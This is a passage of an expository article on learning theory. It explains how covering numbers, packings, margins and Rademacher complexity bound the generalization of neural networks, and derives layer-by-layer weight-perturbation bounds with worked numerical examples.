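# Covering Numbers and Chaining for Neural Networks: Bounding a Function Class by Perturbing Its Weights Layer by Layer

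## Covers, network classes and generalization: the background

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain the set. In statistical learning theory the set is usually a class of functions, such as all those a neural network of a given shape can compute as its weights vary, and the radius is a tolerance for error. Such a class has infinitely many members, but a finite list of functions can come within the tolerance of every one. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm measures the size of the class. We can use this logarithm to bound how much worse a trained network will do on new data than on its training data.

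The usual way to build a cover for a class of neural networks is to perturb the weights. One replaces each layer's weight matrix with a nearby matrix from a finite set and bounds how much the network's output changes. The size of the cover depends on the number of layers and the size of the weights and, in some versions of the argument, depends heavily on the number of neurons.

### Networks and their function classes

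A feedforward network alternates between multiplying by a matrix and applying a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, treat a network with $L$ layers as a composition of such steps:

$$u_0=x,\qquad u_i=\sigma_i(A_iu_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\ldots,L,\qquad F_A(x)=u_L.$$

Here $x$ is the input vector and $F_A(x)$ is the network's output. Layer $i$ has weight matrix $A_i$, activation $\sigma_i$ and output $u_i$. Each row of $A_i$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and $W$ is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer. The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and $\rho_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\sigma_i$. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has Lipschitz constant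 1. Many networks also add a constant, called the bias, at each neuron; an extra input that always equals 1 has the same effect.

When the shape of the network is fixed and the weights range over some set, such as all matrices with entries between $-B$ and $B$ or all matrices whose norm stays below a limit, the resulting functions form the function class $\mathcal F$. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, distinguish a network's configuration (its weights) from its realization (the function it computes), because several configurations can have the same realization. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the matrices but not the function. A cover of $\mathcal F$ only has to approximate functions, so one built from a list of weight settings may have more elements than necessary.

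### Why the bound must hold for the whole class

Training starts from $n$ independent examples $(x_i,y_i)$ drawn from an unknown distribution. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. The risk $R(f)$ of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on a new example, the empirical risk $\hat R(f)$ is its average loss on the training examples, and the generalization gap is $R(f)-\hat R(f)$.

For a single function chosen before seeing the data, the gap is easy to control. If the loss lies in an interval of length $C$, then by Hoeffding's inequality the gap exceeds $t$ in absolute value with probability at most $2\exp(-2nt^2/C^2)$. Training, however, picks its function after seeing the data and favours functions with a small empirical risk. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and there are ten training examples. One fixed function predicts all ten labels correctly with probability 1 in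 1,024. Among 1,024 functions that guess independently, at least one predicts all ten correctly with probability about 63%, although each is wrong half the time on new data.

The standard remedy is to bound the largest gap between true and empirical risk over all of $\mathcal F$, so that the bound holds for whichever function training ends on. Petersen and Zech (2025) show in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that if training finds the function in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest empirical risk, its true risk exceeds the best risk any function could achieve by at most twice the largest absolute gap, plus the error from restricting attention to $\mathcal F$. The bound is pessimistic because it must also hold for functions that training would never reach.

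### From finite classes to finite lists

Suppose first that the class has only $N$ members. The probability that at least one of $N$ events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so some function in the class has a gap above $t$ with probability at most $2N\exp(-2nt^2/C^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the finite-class bound in Petersen and Zech's textbook. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

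$$|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\le C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The gap is thus of order $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, which grows slowly with $N$. With losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.023 for a thousand functions and 0.030 for a million.

The finite-class bound is infinite for an infinite class, so we approximate the class by a finite list of functions. Suppose the loss changes by at most $\lambda$ times the change in the prediction, and suppose $f$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of some listed function $g$ on every input. Then $R(f)$ and $\hat R(f)$ differ from $R(g)$ and $\hat R(g)$, respectively, by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. The gap of $f$ is therefore at most the gap of $g$ plus $2\lambda\varepsilon$, and the finite-class bound applies to the gap of $g$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the approximation error but lengthens the list. Petersen and Zech let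 the radius shrink as a power of $n$; with $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, the approximation error falls at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Dudley's integral improves on this argument by using many radii at once.

### Covers, packings and metric entropy

Let $d(f,g)$ be a distance between functions. An $\varepsilon$-cover of $\mathcal F$ is a finite set that has a member within distance $\varepsilon$ of every function in $\mathcal F$. The covering number $N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,d)$ is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-cover, and the metric entropy is its logarithm. Logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise. Ou and Bölcskei use base 2, which multiplies every entropy by about 1.44.

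To show that no short list will do, one needs packings. An $\varepsilon$-packing is a set of functions in $\mathcal F$ that all lie more than $\varepsilon$ apart from one another, and the packing number $M(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,d)$ is the size of the largest one. The two numbers bound each other:

$$M(2\varepsilon,\mathcal F,d)\le N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,d)\le M(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,d).$$

The left inequality holds because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ cannot contain two functions more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so a cover must have a separate ball for each member of a $2\varepsilon$-packing. The right inequality holds because a largest $\varepsilon$-packing is also an $\varepsilon$-cover. If some function in the class lay more than $\varepsilon$ from every member of the packing, adding it would give a larger packing. Ou and Bölcskei's lower bounds on the covering numbers of ReLU networks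 start from the left inequality.

As an example, take the class of functions $x\mapsto wx$ with one weight $w$ in $[-1,1]$ and inputs $x$ in $[0,1]$, and let the distance between two functions be their largest difference over all inputs. Two functions with slopes $w$ and $v$ differ most at $x=1$, so their distance is $|w-v|$ and the class behaves like an interval of length 2. Each ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains slopes from an interval of length at most $2\varepsilon$, so the covering number is $1/\varepsilon$, rounded up. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the ten slopes $-0.9,-0.7,\ldots,0.9$ form a smallest cover, and the metric entropy is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. The packing number is 10 at radius 0.2 and 20 at radius 0.1, so the left inequality holds with equality. Halving the radius doubles the size of the smallest cover but adds only $\ln 2$ to the entropy.

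### Which distance, and which centres

The example used the uniform distance, the largest difference over all inputs. Ou and Bölcskei's coverings control this distance over the whole input cube. The empirical distance uses the training inputs alone, for instance through the root mean square

$$d_n(f,g)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The empirical distance $d_n$ never exceeds the uniform distance, so a uniform cover is also an empirical cover, and the empirical covering number can be much smaller. If the training inputs in the example have root mean square 0.5, then $d_n$ equals $0.5\,|w-v|$, and five slopes instead of ten suffice at radius 0.1. Bartlett and colleagues also measure distance on the data, but they sum the squares without dividing by $n$. A radius $\varepsilon$ in their theorem therefore corresponds to $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ in the root-mean-square distance,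 and comparing bounds from different papers requires this conversion.

The empirical covering number is smaller, but the simple argument above for bounding the risk does not work with an empirical cover, because two functions can agree on every training input and differ everywhere else. Rademacher complexity, defined below, lets us bound the risk using empirical covers.

Authors also differ on whether the members of a cover must belong to the class. A proper cover takes all its members from $\mathcal F$, while an external cover may use any function in the surrounding space. If a class consists only of $x\mapsto x$ and $x\mapsto -x$ on $[0,1]$, the zero function alone is an external cover at radius 1, but a proper cover needs both functions. Replacing each centre of an external cover at radius $\varepsilon$ with a class member from its ball gives a proper cover that is no larger, at radius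 $2\varepsilon$, so the two definitions differ by at most a factor of two in the radius. Bartlett and colleagues use proper covers, as do Ou and Bölcskei. Petersen and Zech define external covers, but the proof of their generalization bound takes its centres from the class, which in general requires doubling the radius. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics also describes an "absolute" entropy, which uses no centres and counts subsets of diameter at most $2\varepsilon$.

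### Measuring a weight matrix

For networks the constraints on the class usually take the form of norms of the weight matrices. Three norms matter most, and the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

separates them. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. This matrix stretches every vector by exactly 5, so its spectral norm is 5. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. The (2,1) norm adds up the Euclidean lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors, here $5+5=10$. (Bartlett and colleagues define the norm by columns and apply it to the transposed matrix, which comes to the same thing.) If both neurons had the incoming weights $(3,4)$, the Frobenius and (2,1) norms would stay as they are, but the spectral norm would rise to 7.07, because both neurons would respond to the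 same direction.

The spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm, which is at most the (2,1) norm. Here $s_i$ is a bound on the spectral norm of $A_i$, and $b_i$ is a bound on the (2,1) norm of the difference between $A_i$ and a reference matrix fixed before training, such as zero, the identity or the initial weights.

### Margins and random signs

A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss that counts errors jumps between 0 and 1, so two networks with almost identical scores can have different losses, and a cover of the scores does not control the errors. Margins solve this problem. A network's margin on an example is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.8.

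The ramp loss at margin $\gamma>0$ equals 1 when the margin is negative, 0 when the margin exceeds $\gamma$, and falls linearly in between. At $\gamma=1$ the example just given has ramp loss 0.2. The expected ramp loss is at least the probability of a wrong prediction. The ramp loss changes by at most $1/\gamma$ per unit change in the margin. If two score vectors lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, their margins differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ and their ramp losses by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so a cover of the scores at scale $\varepsilon$ gives a cover of the losses at scale $2\varepsilon/\gamma$.

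Rademacher complexity connects those losses on the sample to the risk. For a class $\mathcal H$ of real-valued functions and examples $z_1,\ldots,z_n$ it is

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i h(z_i),$$

where the $\xi_i$ are independent random signs, plus or minus one with equal probability. It measures how well the class can correlate with pure noise. A single function has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of plus and minus ones has complexity 1. For the functions $x\mapsto wx$ above, the best slope is always 1 or $-1$, and the complexity is at most $r/\sqrt n$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the training inputs.

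Bartlett and colleagues start from a standard result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class has an error probability of at most its average ramp loss on the training set, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, plus $3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. They then use covering numbers to bound the Rademacher complexity. By their account, earlier work mostly handled the scores one class at a time, which introduced a factor of the square root of the number of classes. Covering the whole score vector avoids any explicit dependence on that number.

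### Why counting labellings fails

An older approach ignores the scores and counts how many different labellings of the training set the class can produce. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of two-valued functions can label in every possible way. The number of parameters does not determine it. Petersen and Zech point out that the functions that output 1 where $\sin(wx)\ge 0$ and 0 elsewhere have one parameter, $w$, and infinite VC dimension.

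Standard networks can fit random labels on their training sets. If a class can produce all $2^n$ labellings of $n$ points, then $\ln N$ in the finite-class bound becomes $n\ln 2$. The sample size cancels, and the bound stays at about 0.59 however much data there is, which is worse than the 0.5 error of a coin toss. Bartlett and colleagues call any analysis that relies only on such counts "doomed", since it cannot distinguish the network class from the set of all functions. Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity depend on the size of the outputs as well as their signs, so they can distinguish a network that fits its labels with a wide margin and small weights from one that needs large weights to fit them.

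### Early history

Kolmogorov published the basic idea in a 1956 note on totally bounded metric spaces. *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959) developed it at length, with entropy defined as the logarithm of a covering number and capacity as the logarithm of a packing number. The subject was at first part of approximation theory. The bibliography of *Metric entropy and approximation* (Lorentz, 1966) lists entropy estimates for analytic functions, periodic functions and functions of bounded variation.

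Learning theorists at first tied the data a network needs to its number of weights. Baum and Haussler did so for networks of threshold units in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, and also proved that with too few examples any learning algorithm will fail on some distributions. In practice networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights. In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, offered an explanation. For a network of $L$ layers of sigmoid units (smooth, bounded activations) in which the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most $a$, the error probability exceeds a margin-based training error by an amount of order

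$$(ca)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $p$ is the input dimension and $c$ a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear. Depth does, and severely: the exponent is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten. The proof already covers the outputs of successive layers, and it uses a lemma of Maurey's that replaces a large weighted combination of units by a short average.

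Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 book *Neural Network Learning* gives two kinds of bound in the chapter *The Dimensions of Neural Networks*, one that grows with the number of parameters and one that grows only with their magnitude. The later literature divides the same way. A grid cover rounds every weight, and its metric entropy is proportional to the number of parameters. A norm-based cover instead approximates a layer's outputs on the data, and its metric entropy depends on the norms of the weights and data, and only logarithmically on the layer's size.

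### Three meanings of "chaining"

The word "chaining" has three meanings in this field, and separate names help to avoid confusion. Chaining over scales is the classical technique, which Asadi and Abbe (2019), in *Chaining Meets Chain Rule*, trace to Kolmogorov and Dudley. It approximates each function $f$ by a sequence $f_1,f_2,\ldots,f_k$ of ever finer approximations, writes

$$f=f_1+(f_2-f_1)+\cdots+(f_k-f_{k-1})+(f-f_k),$$

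and bounds each difference separately. The differences are small, so adding up their costs often gives a much tighter result than a single union bound over a fine cover.

In the same paper, Asadi and Abbe propose chaining over layers, which keeps the telescoping sum but builds the approximations from the network's layers. The first approximation uses the network's first weight matrix and reference matrices for all the other layers, the second uses the network's first two weight matrices, and so on until the last, which is the full network.

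Cover composition combines one cover per layer into a cover of the whole network. Unlike chaining over scales, it does not use a telescoping sum over increasingly fine approximations. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) refers to cover composition when it describes the need to "chain the covering number bounds of each layer", and a proof in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) still proceeds by "stringing together the covering numbers of each individual layer". A single argument can use both methods, as when Bartlett and colleagues combine the layer covers and then apply Dudley's integral to the result.

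## How a change in one layer's weights reaches the output

To build a cover of a network class from a list of weight matrices, we need to know how far the output moves when the weights change a little. Let $A_1,\ldots,A_L$ be the original matrices and $\hat A_i=A_i+\Delta_i$ the perturbed ones, and let $u_i$ and $\hat u_i$ be the outputs of layer $i$ in the two networks on the same input $x$. We write $\|v\|$ for the Euclidean length of a vector and $\|A\|_\sigma$ for the spectral norm of a matrix. For now we assume that there are no biases, that every activation satisfies $\sigma_i(0)=0$ (as ReLU does), and that $s_i$ is at least as large as the spectral norms of $A_i$ and $\hat A_i$.

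### Changing one layer

Suppose that only layer $j$ changes. The layers below it compute what they computed before, so layer $j$ receives the same signal $u_{j-1}$. Its matrix product shifts by $\Delta_ju_{j-1}$, a vector of length at most $\|\Delta_j\|_\sigma\|u_{j-1}\|$. The activation of layer $j$ stretches this shift by at most $\rho_j$, and each higher layer $i$ stretches it by at most $\rho_is_i$. The output therefore moves by at most

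$$\|\Delta_j\|_\sigma\;\cdot\;\|u_{j-1}\|\;\cdot\;\rho_j\prod_{i>j}\rho_is_i .$$

Changing one layer's weight matrix changes the network's output by at most the size of the perturbation, times the size of the matrix's input, times the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that follows the matrix.

The layers below limit the size of the signal. Since $\sigma_i(0)=0$, the length of $u_i$ is the distance between $\sigma_i(A_iu_{i-1})$ and $\sigma_i(0)$, which is at most $\rho_is_i\|u_{i-1}\|$. Applying this from the input up to layer $j-1$ turns the bound into

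$$\|x\|\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\rho_i\Big)\Big(\prod_{i\ne j}s_i\Big)\|\Delta_j\|_\sigma .$$

The product includes the norm of every layer except the changed layer $j$. The layers below $j$ can amplify the signal and the layers above it can amplify the error, so their norms enter the product in the same way.

### Changing every layer

When all the matrices change, we can swap them one at a time. Let $G_j$ be the network that uses the perturbed matrices in its first $j$ layers and the original ones in the rest. Then $G_0$ is the original network, $G_L$ is the perturbed one, and

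$$F_{\hat A}-F_A=(G_1-G_0)+(G_2-G_1)+\cdots+(G_L-G_{L-1}).$$

The networks $G_j$ and $G_{j-1}$ differ only in layer $j$, so the one-layer bound applies to each difference. By the triangle inequality the errors add up to at most

$$\|F_{\hat A}(x)-F_A(x)\|\;\le\;\|x\|\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\rho_is_i\Big)\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\|\Delta_j\|_\sigma}{s_j}.$$

The factor in front of the sum is the greatest length the output can have under the norm constraints, and it includes the product of the layers' norm bounds. The sum adds up the perturbations, each divided by its layer's norm bound.

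A recursion gives the same result and follows the error upwards through the network. Let $e_i=\|\hat u_i-u_i\|$, with $e_0=0$ because both networks see the same input. Adding and subtracting $A_i\hat u_{i-1}$ gives

$$\hat A_i\hat u_{i-1}-A_iu_{i-1}=A_i(\hat u_{i-1}-u_{i-1})+\Delta_i\hat u_{i-1},$$

and therefore

$$e_i\le\rho_i\big(s_i\,e_{i-1}+\|\Delta_i\|_\sigma\|\hat u_{i-1}\|\big).$$

Each layer scales the error from earlier layers and adds a new error from the change in its own weights. Unrolling the recursion from $i=L$ down to $i=1$ gives one term per layer, the same terms as in the swapping argument.

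Bartlett and colleagues use this recursion but leave the new error as a number $\varepsilon_i$, the distance between the outputs of $A_i$ and $\hat A_i$ on the perturbed signals from the training data. The bound then does not involve the spectral norm of $\Delta_i$. Norm-based covers depend on this, because they can replace $A_i$ with a matrix $\hat A_i$ that is far from it but gives nearly the same outputs on those signals.

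### Growth with depth

Suppose three ReLU layers each have spectral norm 2, the input has length 1, and each layer's weights are perturbed by a matrix of spectral norm 0.01. The inputs to the three layers then have lengths of at most 1, 2 and 4. The error after the first layer is at most 0.01. The second layer can double this to 0.02 and add up to $0.01\times2$, for a total of 0.04. The third can double that to 0.08 and add up to $0.01\times4$, for a total of 0.12. The swapping argument gives the same total, with each layer's perturbation contributing 0.04.

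This calculation ignores that the perturbed matrices may have norm 2.01. If they do, the worst case is $2.01^3-2^3\approx0.1206$, so the first-order figure is accurate here. The table repeats the calculation for ten layers.

| Layers | Spectral norm of each | Output change, to first order | Worst case with norms also growing by 0.01 | Largest output of the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
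| 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.1206 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 1 |

When the norms are 2, going from three layers to ten multiplies the error bound by more than 400. To keep the bound at 0.1 in the ten-layer network, each matrix must stay within about 0.00002 of the original. When the norms are 1, the bound grows only in proportion to depth. The bound is a larger share of the largest possible output in the third network (10 percent) than in the second (5 percent), because a change of 0.01 is a larger fraction of a matrix of norm 1 than of a matrix of norm 2.

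No argument that uses only the spectral norms can improve the figures in the fourth column, because a network with one neuron per layer attains them. If every weight in that network changes from 2 to 2.01 and the input is 1, the output changes from $2^L$ to $2.01^L$.

### The entrywise version

A computer that stores weights to limited precision changes individual entries, so the natural measure of a perturbation is often $h$, the largest change in any single weight or bias. Ou and Bölcskei use a lemma of this kind to build their covers. It concerns two ReLU networks with the same number of layers and the same layer widths, no activation after the last layer, inputs in the cube $[0,1]^d$, and all weights and biases of magnitude at most $B$, where $B\ge1$. On every input, no output coordinate differs by more than

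$$L\,(W+1)^L\,B^{L-1}\,h .$$

The proof is in Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*. It follows the recursion above but measures vectors by their largest coordinate. A neuron adds at most $W$ products and a bias. If the incoming coordinates are at most 1, the first layer's outputs are thus at most $WB+B=(W+1)B$, and by induction those of layer $k$ are at most $(W+1)^kB^k$. The error after layer $k$ then satisfies

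$$e_k\le W h\,(W+1)^{k-1}B^{k-1}+h+WB\,e_{k-1}.$$

The first term comes from the changed weights acting on the signal, the second from the changed bias, and the third from the error from the previous layer. Induction gives $e_k\le k(W+1)^kB^{k-1}h$, and setting $k=L$ gives the lemma.

The factor $W$ comes from converting a bound on a matrix's entries into a bound on its operator norm. If every entry of a $W\times W$ matrix is at most $h$ in magnitude, its Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{W^2h^2}=Wh$, and so is its spectral norm. The matrix whose entries all equal $h$ attains this bound, since it multiplies the vector of all ones by $Wh$. The lemma uses this conversion in every layer, for the weights as well as for the perturbation, so the width appears with exponent $L$.

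That exponent disappears if we constrain the operator norms of the weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, quote an earlier bound of $(W\|x\|_\infty+1)\,W L^2R^{L-1}h$ for bias-free networks. Here $R$ limits an operator norm of every weight matrix, and $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest input coordinate. $W$ appears only to the second power, however deep the network is.

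The spectral and entrywise bounds can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose ten layers of width 100 have spectral norm 1, and every weight moves by at most 0.0001. Each perturbation then has spectral norm at most 0.01, and the spectral bound is about 0.1 for an input of length 1. The entrywise bound with $B=1$ is about $10^{17}$. The two bounds apply to different classes, because a matrix with entries up to 1 can have spectral norm 100. The entrywise bound is nearly the best possible for its own class. When all weights equal $B$, all inputs equal 1 and there are no biases, the output is $(WB)^L$, and reducing each weight by a small $h$ lowers the output by about $LW^LB^{L-1}h$. The lemma's bound differs from this only in having $W+1$ in place of $W$.

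The extra 1 comes from the biases. In *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020) account for the biases separately and obtain the bound $L(WR_x+2)(WB)^{L-1}h$ when $WB\ge2$, where $R_x$ is the largest input coordinate. For three layers of width 100 with $B=R_x=1$, this multiplies $h$ by 3.06 million, compared with 3.09 million in the lemma. Either bound works for a cover that rounds every weight, because a finer grid increases the metric entropy only logarithmically.

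Random perturbations change the output much less than the all-equal matrix does. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) shows that if the entries of each $\Delta_i$ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\tau$, then with probability at least one half every layer's perturbation has spectral norm at most $\tau\sqrt{2W\ln(4LW)}$. For ten layers of width 1,000 this bound is about $146\,\tau$, whereas a matrix with all entries equal to $\tau$ has norm $1{,}000\,\tau$. A cover must approximate every network in the class, so it cannot use the smaller figure without further argument.

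### The relative version

The swapping argument assumed that $s_i$ limits both the original and the perturbed matrices. Neyshabur and colleagues prove a version that refers only to the original norms. They assume ReLU activations, no biases, inputs of bounded length, and perturbations with $\|\Delta_i\|_\sigma\le\|A_i\|_\sigma/L$ in every layer. The output then changes by at most

$$e\,\|x\|\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\|\Delta_j\|_\sigma}{\|A_j\|_\sigma},$$

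where $e\approx2.718$. Their proof splits the error the other way round: the perturbed matrix acts on the old error, and $\Delta_i$ acts on the original signal. Each perturbed matrix has norm at most $(1+1/L)\|A_i\|_\sigma$, so the excess over the original norms accumulates to at most $(1+1/L)^L$, which is less than $e$ at any depth.

The factor $e$ covers perturbations of the full permitted size, so the bound is loose for smaller ones. In the network with ten layers of norm 2, each layer may change by up to 0.2. If each changes by only 0.01, the lemma gives a bound of 139, while the true worst case is 52.4. When each perturbation is at most a fraction $c/L$ of its layer's norm, the same proof gives $e^c$ in place of $e$. In this example $c=0.05$, and the bound falls to 53.8. At the full permitted size, $c=1$, the worst possible change is $(1+1/L)^L-1$ times the product of the norms and $\|x\|$.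 For deep networks this multiplier approaches 1.72, compared with 2.72 in the lemma, so the bound could be improved by a factor of at most about 1.6.

Measuring perturbations relative to the norms suits ReLU networks, because multiplying one matrix by a positive constant and dividing another by it leaves the function unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues use this invariance to give all layers the same spectral norm, then use the lemma to derive a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of generalization bound for randomly perturbed predictors. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* notes that others have since extended the lemma to graph neural networks.

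### The version near a norm-one initialization

Exponential growth with depth comes from layers whose norms exceed 1 by a fixed amount. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Size-free generalization bounds for convolutional neural networks*, consider networks that start from matrices of spectral norm 1 and stay close to them. Let $\beta_i$ be the spectral norm of the difference between layer $i$ and its initial value, and suppose these distances sum to at most $\beta$. Layer $i$ then has norm at most $1+\beta_i$. For a fixed sum the product of these terms is largest when all the distances are equal, so

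$$\prod_{i=1}^L(1+\beta_i)\le\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{L}\Big)^L\le e^\beta .$$

If inputs have length at most 1, and activations have Lipschitz constant 1 and never lengthen a vector, then the outputs of two networks within this distance of the initialization differ by at most $e^\beta\sum_j\|\Delta_j\|_\sigma$. If the loss changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of output, the two networks' losses differ by at most $\lambda$ times this bound. Long and Sedghi prove the bound for convolutional layers, using the spectral norm of the matrix that carries out the convolution, and extend it to fully connected layers.

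Depth no longer appears in the multiplier. If ten layers each move 0.1 from their initial values, $\beta$ is 1 and the multiplier is at most 2.72; a hundred layers that each move 0.01 have the same limit. But $\beta$ sums the movement over layers, so if all ten layers move by 1, the multiplier is about 22,000. Long and Sedghi cite theoretical work suggesting that wide networks can fit their data after their weights move only a short distance. If the starting norms are as high as $1+\nu$ and the inputs have length up to $\chi$, the multiplier becomes $\chi e^{\nu L+\beta}$. With $\nu=0.1$ and fifty layers, the initialization alone contributes a factor of up to $e^5\approx148$.

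### Activations, inputs and biases

The derivation fails without Lipschitz activations. For example, suppose a threshold unit outputs 1 when $wx\ge1$ and 0 otherwise. At $x=1$, lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.999 switches the output from 1 to 0, and so does any smaller decrease. Tanh and ReLU both have Lipschitz constant 1, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, also fits the assumptions of Bartlett and colleagues.

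We need the condition $\sigma_i(0)=0$ only to bound the signal. The logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ violates it because it equals 1/2 at zero, so a layer of $W$ such units outputs a vector of length $\sqrt W/2$ even when its input is zero. But the sigmoid never exceeds 1, so we can use $\sqrt W$ as the signal bound in the recursion. In each layer, the sigmoid still multiplies the error from earlier layers by at most its Lipschitz constant, 1/4.

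Bounded inputs are necessary because a ReLU network without biases is homogeneous. Doubling the input doubles the output, and so doubles the difference between the outputs of two such networks. If the networks compute different functions, this difference is unbounded over the whole input space. On the training set, we can apply the bound to each example, square it and average. The result has the same form, with $d_n$ on the left and the root mean square of the input lengths in place of $\|x\|$, so a few very long inputs matter less than in a uniform bound.

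Biases add one term to the recursion. If the bias vector of layer $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, then

$$e_i\le\rho_i\big(s_i\,e_{i-1}+\|\Delta_i\|_\sigma\|\hat u_{i-1}\|+\|\delta_i\|\big),$$

and the bias itself also lengthens the signal. Treating the bias as the weight on a constant input avoids new terms but has a cost. The input length becomes $\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$, and each layer below the last must pass the constant 1 upwards, which forces its spectral norm to be at least 1. The product of norms over those layers can then no longer benefit from matrices that shrink their inputs.

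### Why the bound is a worst case

For a single layer, the largest shift over all inputs of length at most $H$ is exactly $H\|\Delta\|_\sigma$. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) uses this fact to justify the spectral norm as a measure of weight updates. With several layers, equality requires the input to point in the direction that the first layer stretches most, its image to point in the second layer's most stretched direction, and so on up to the changed layer. The signal that reaches the changed layer must point in the direction that $\Delta$ stretches most, and the resulting error must point in the most stretched direction of each layer above as it reaches that layer.

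A small example shows how much misalignment can matter. Let the matrices of two ReLU layers be

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both weight matrices have spectral norm 2, so the product of norms allows the network to stretch a vector by up to a factor of 4. On inputs with nonnegative coordinates, the network multiplies every vector by 0.2, because each layer shrinks the coordinate that the other enlarges. An error of 0.01 in the first coordinate after layer 1 becomes an error of 0.001 at the output, while the bound allows up to 0.02.

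Errors without a preferred direction also grow less than the spectral norm allows. If an error has independent components with mean zero and equal variance, a matrix $A$ with $m$ columns multiplies its root-mean-square length by the Frobenius norm of $A$ divided by $\sqrt m$. For example, suppose a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and shrinks the 999 perpendicular directions to a tenth. It reduces the root-mean-square length of such an error to about 12 percent of its original value, although its spectral norm is 2. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise describes operator-norm bounds as controlling only worst-case amplification.

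In experiments on trained models, the effect of a weight change also depends on its direction. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) studies knowledge editing, which changes facts stored in a language model by altering its weights. The experimenters grouped the singular directions of a weight matrix by how strongly the matrix stretches them, perturbed one group at a time, and rescaled every perturbation to the same magnitude. Perturbations along the dominant directions reduced the model's general ability far more than those along weak directions, on both the input and the output side of the matrix. The experimenters measured task performance, so the results do not show how far the product of norms overstates the change in the output.

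*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) accounts for alignment between layers by approximating the output change with its first-order expansion in the weights. This expansion uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to one layer's weights. The Jacobian's spectral norm is at most the product of the other layers' norms times the bound on the input, and it can be much smaller when the layers are not aligned. The approximation is reliable only for small perturbations, whereas the swapping bound holds for perturbations of any size. Some later covers also account for alignment, using measured activations instead of norm products.

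### Different weights, same function

The bound can be far too large even when every direction lines up, because very different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network with one neuron in each of two layers and a ReLU after the first computes $4\max(0,x)$ whether its weights are 2 and 2 or 200 and 0.02. The first-layer weights differ by 198 and the second-layer weights by 1.98, so for an input of 1 the swapping bound is $2\times198+200\times1.98=792$, while the true difference is zero. Gonon and colleagues prove that rescaling neurons in this way can make any bound based on ordinary distances between weights arbitrarily loose.

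Their alternative compares paths. A path runs from an input, or from a neuron with a bias, to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Let $\Phi(A)$ be the list of all path values. If no weight has opposite signs in the two networks, the absolute differences between their outputs sum to at most

$$\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|\Phi(A)-\Phi(\hat A)\|_1,$$

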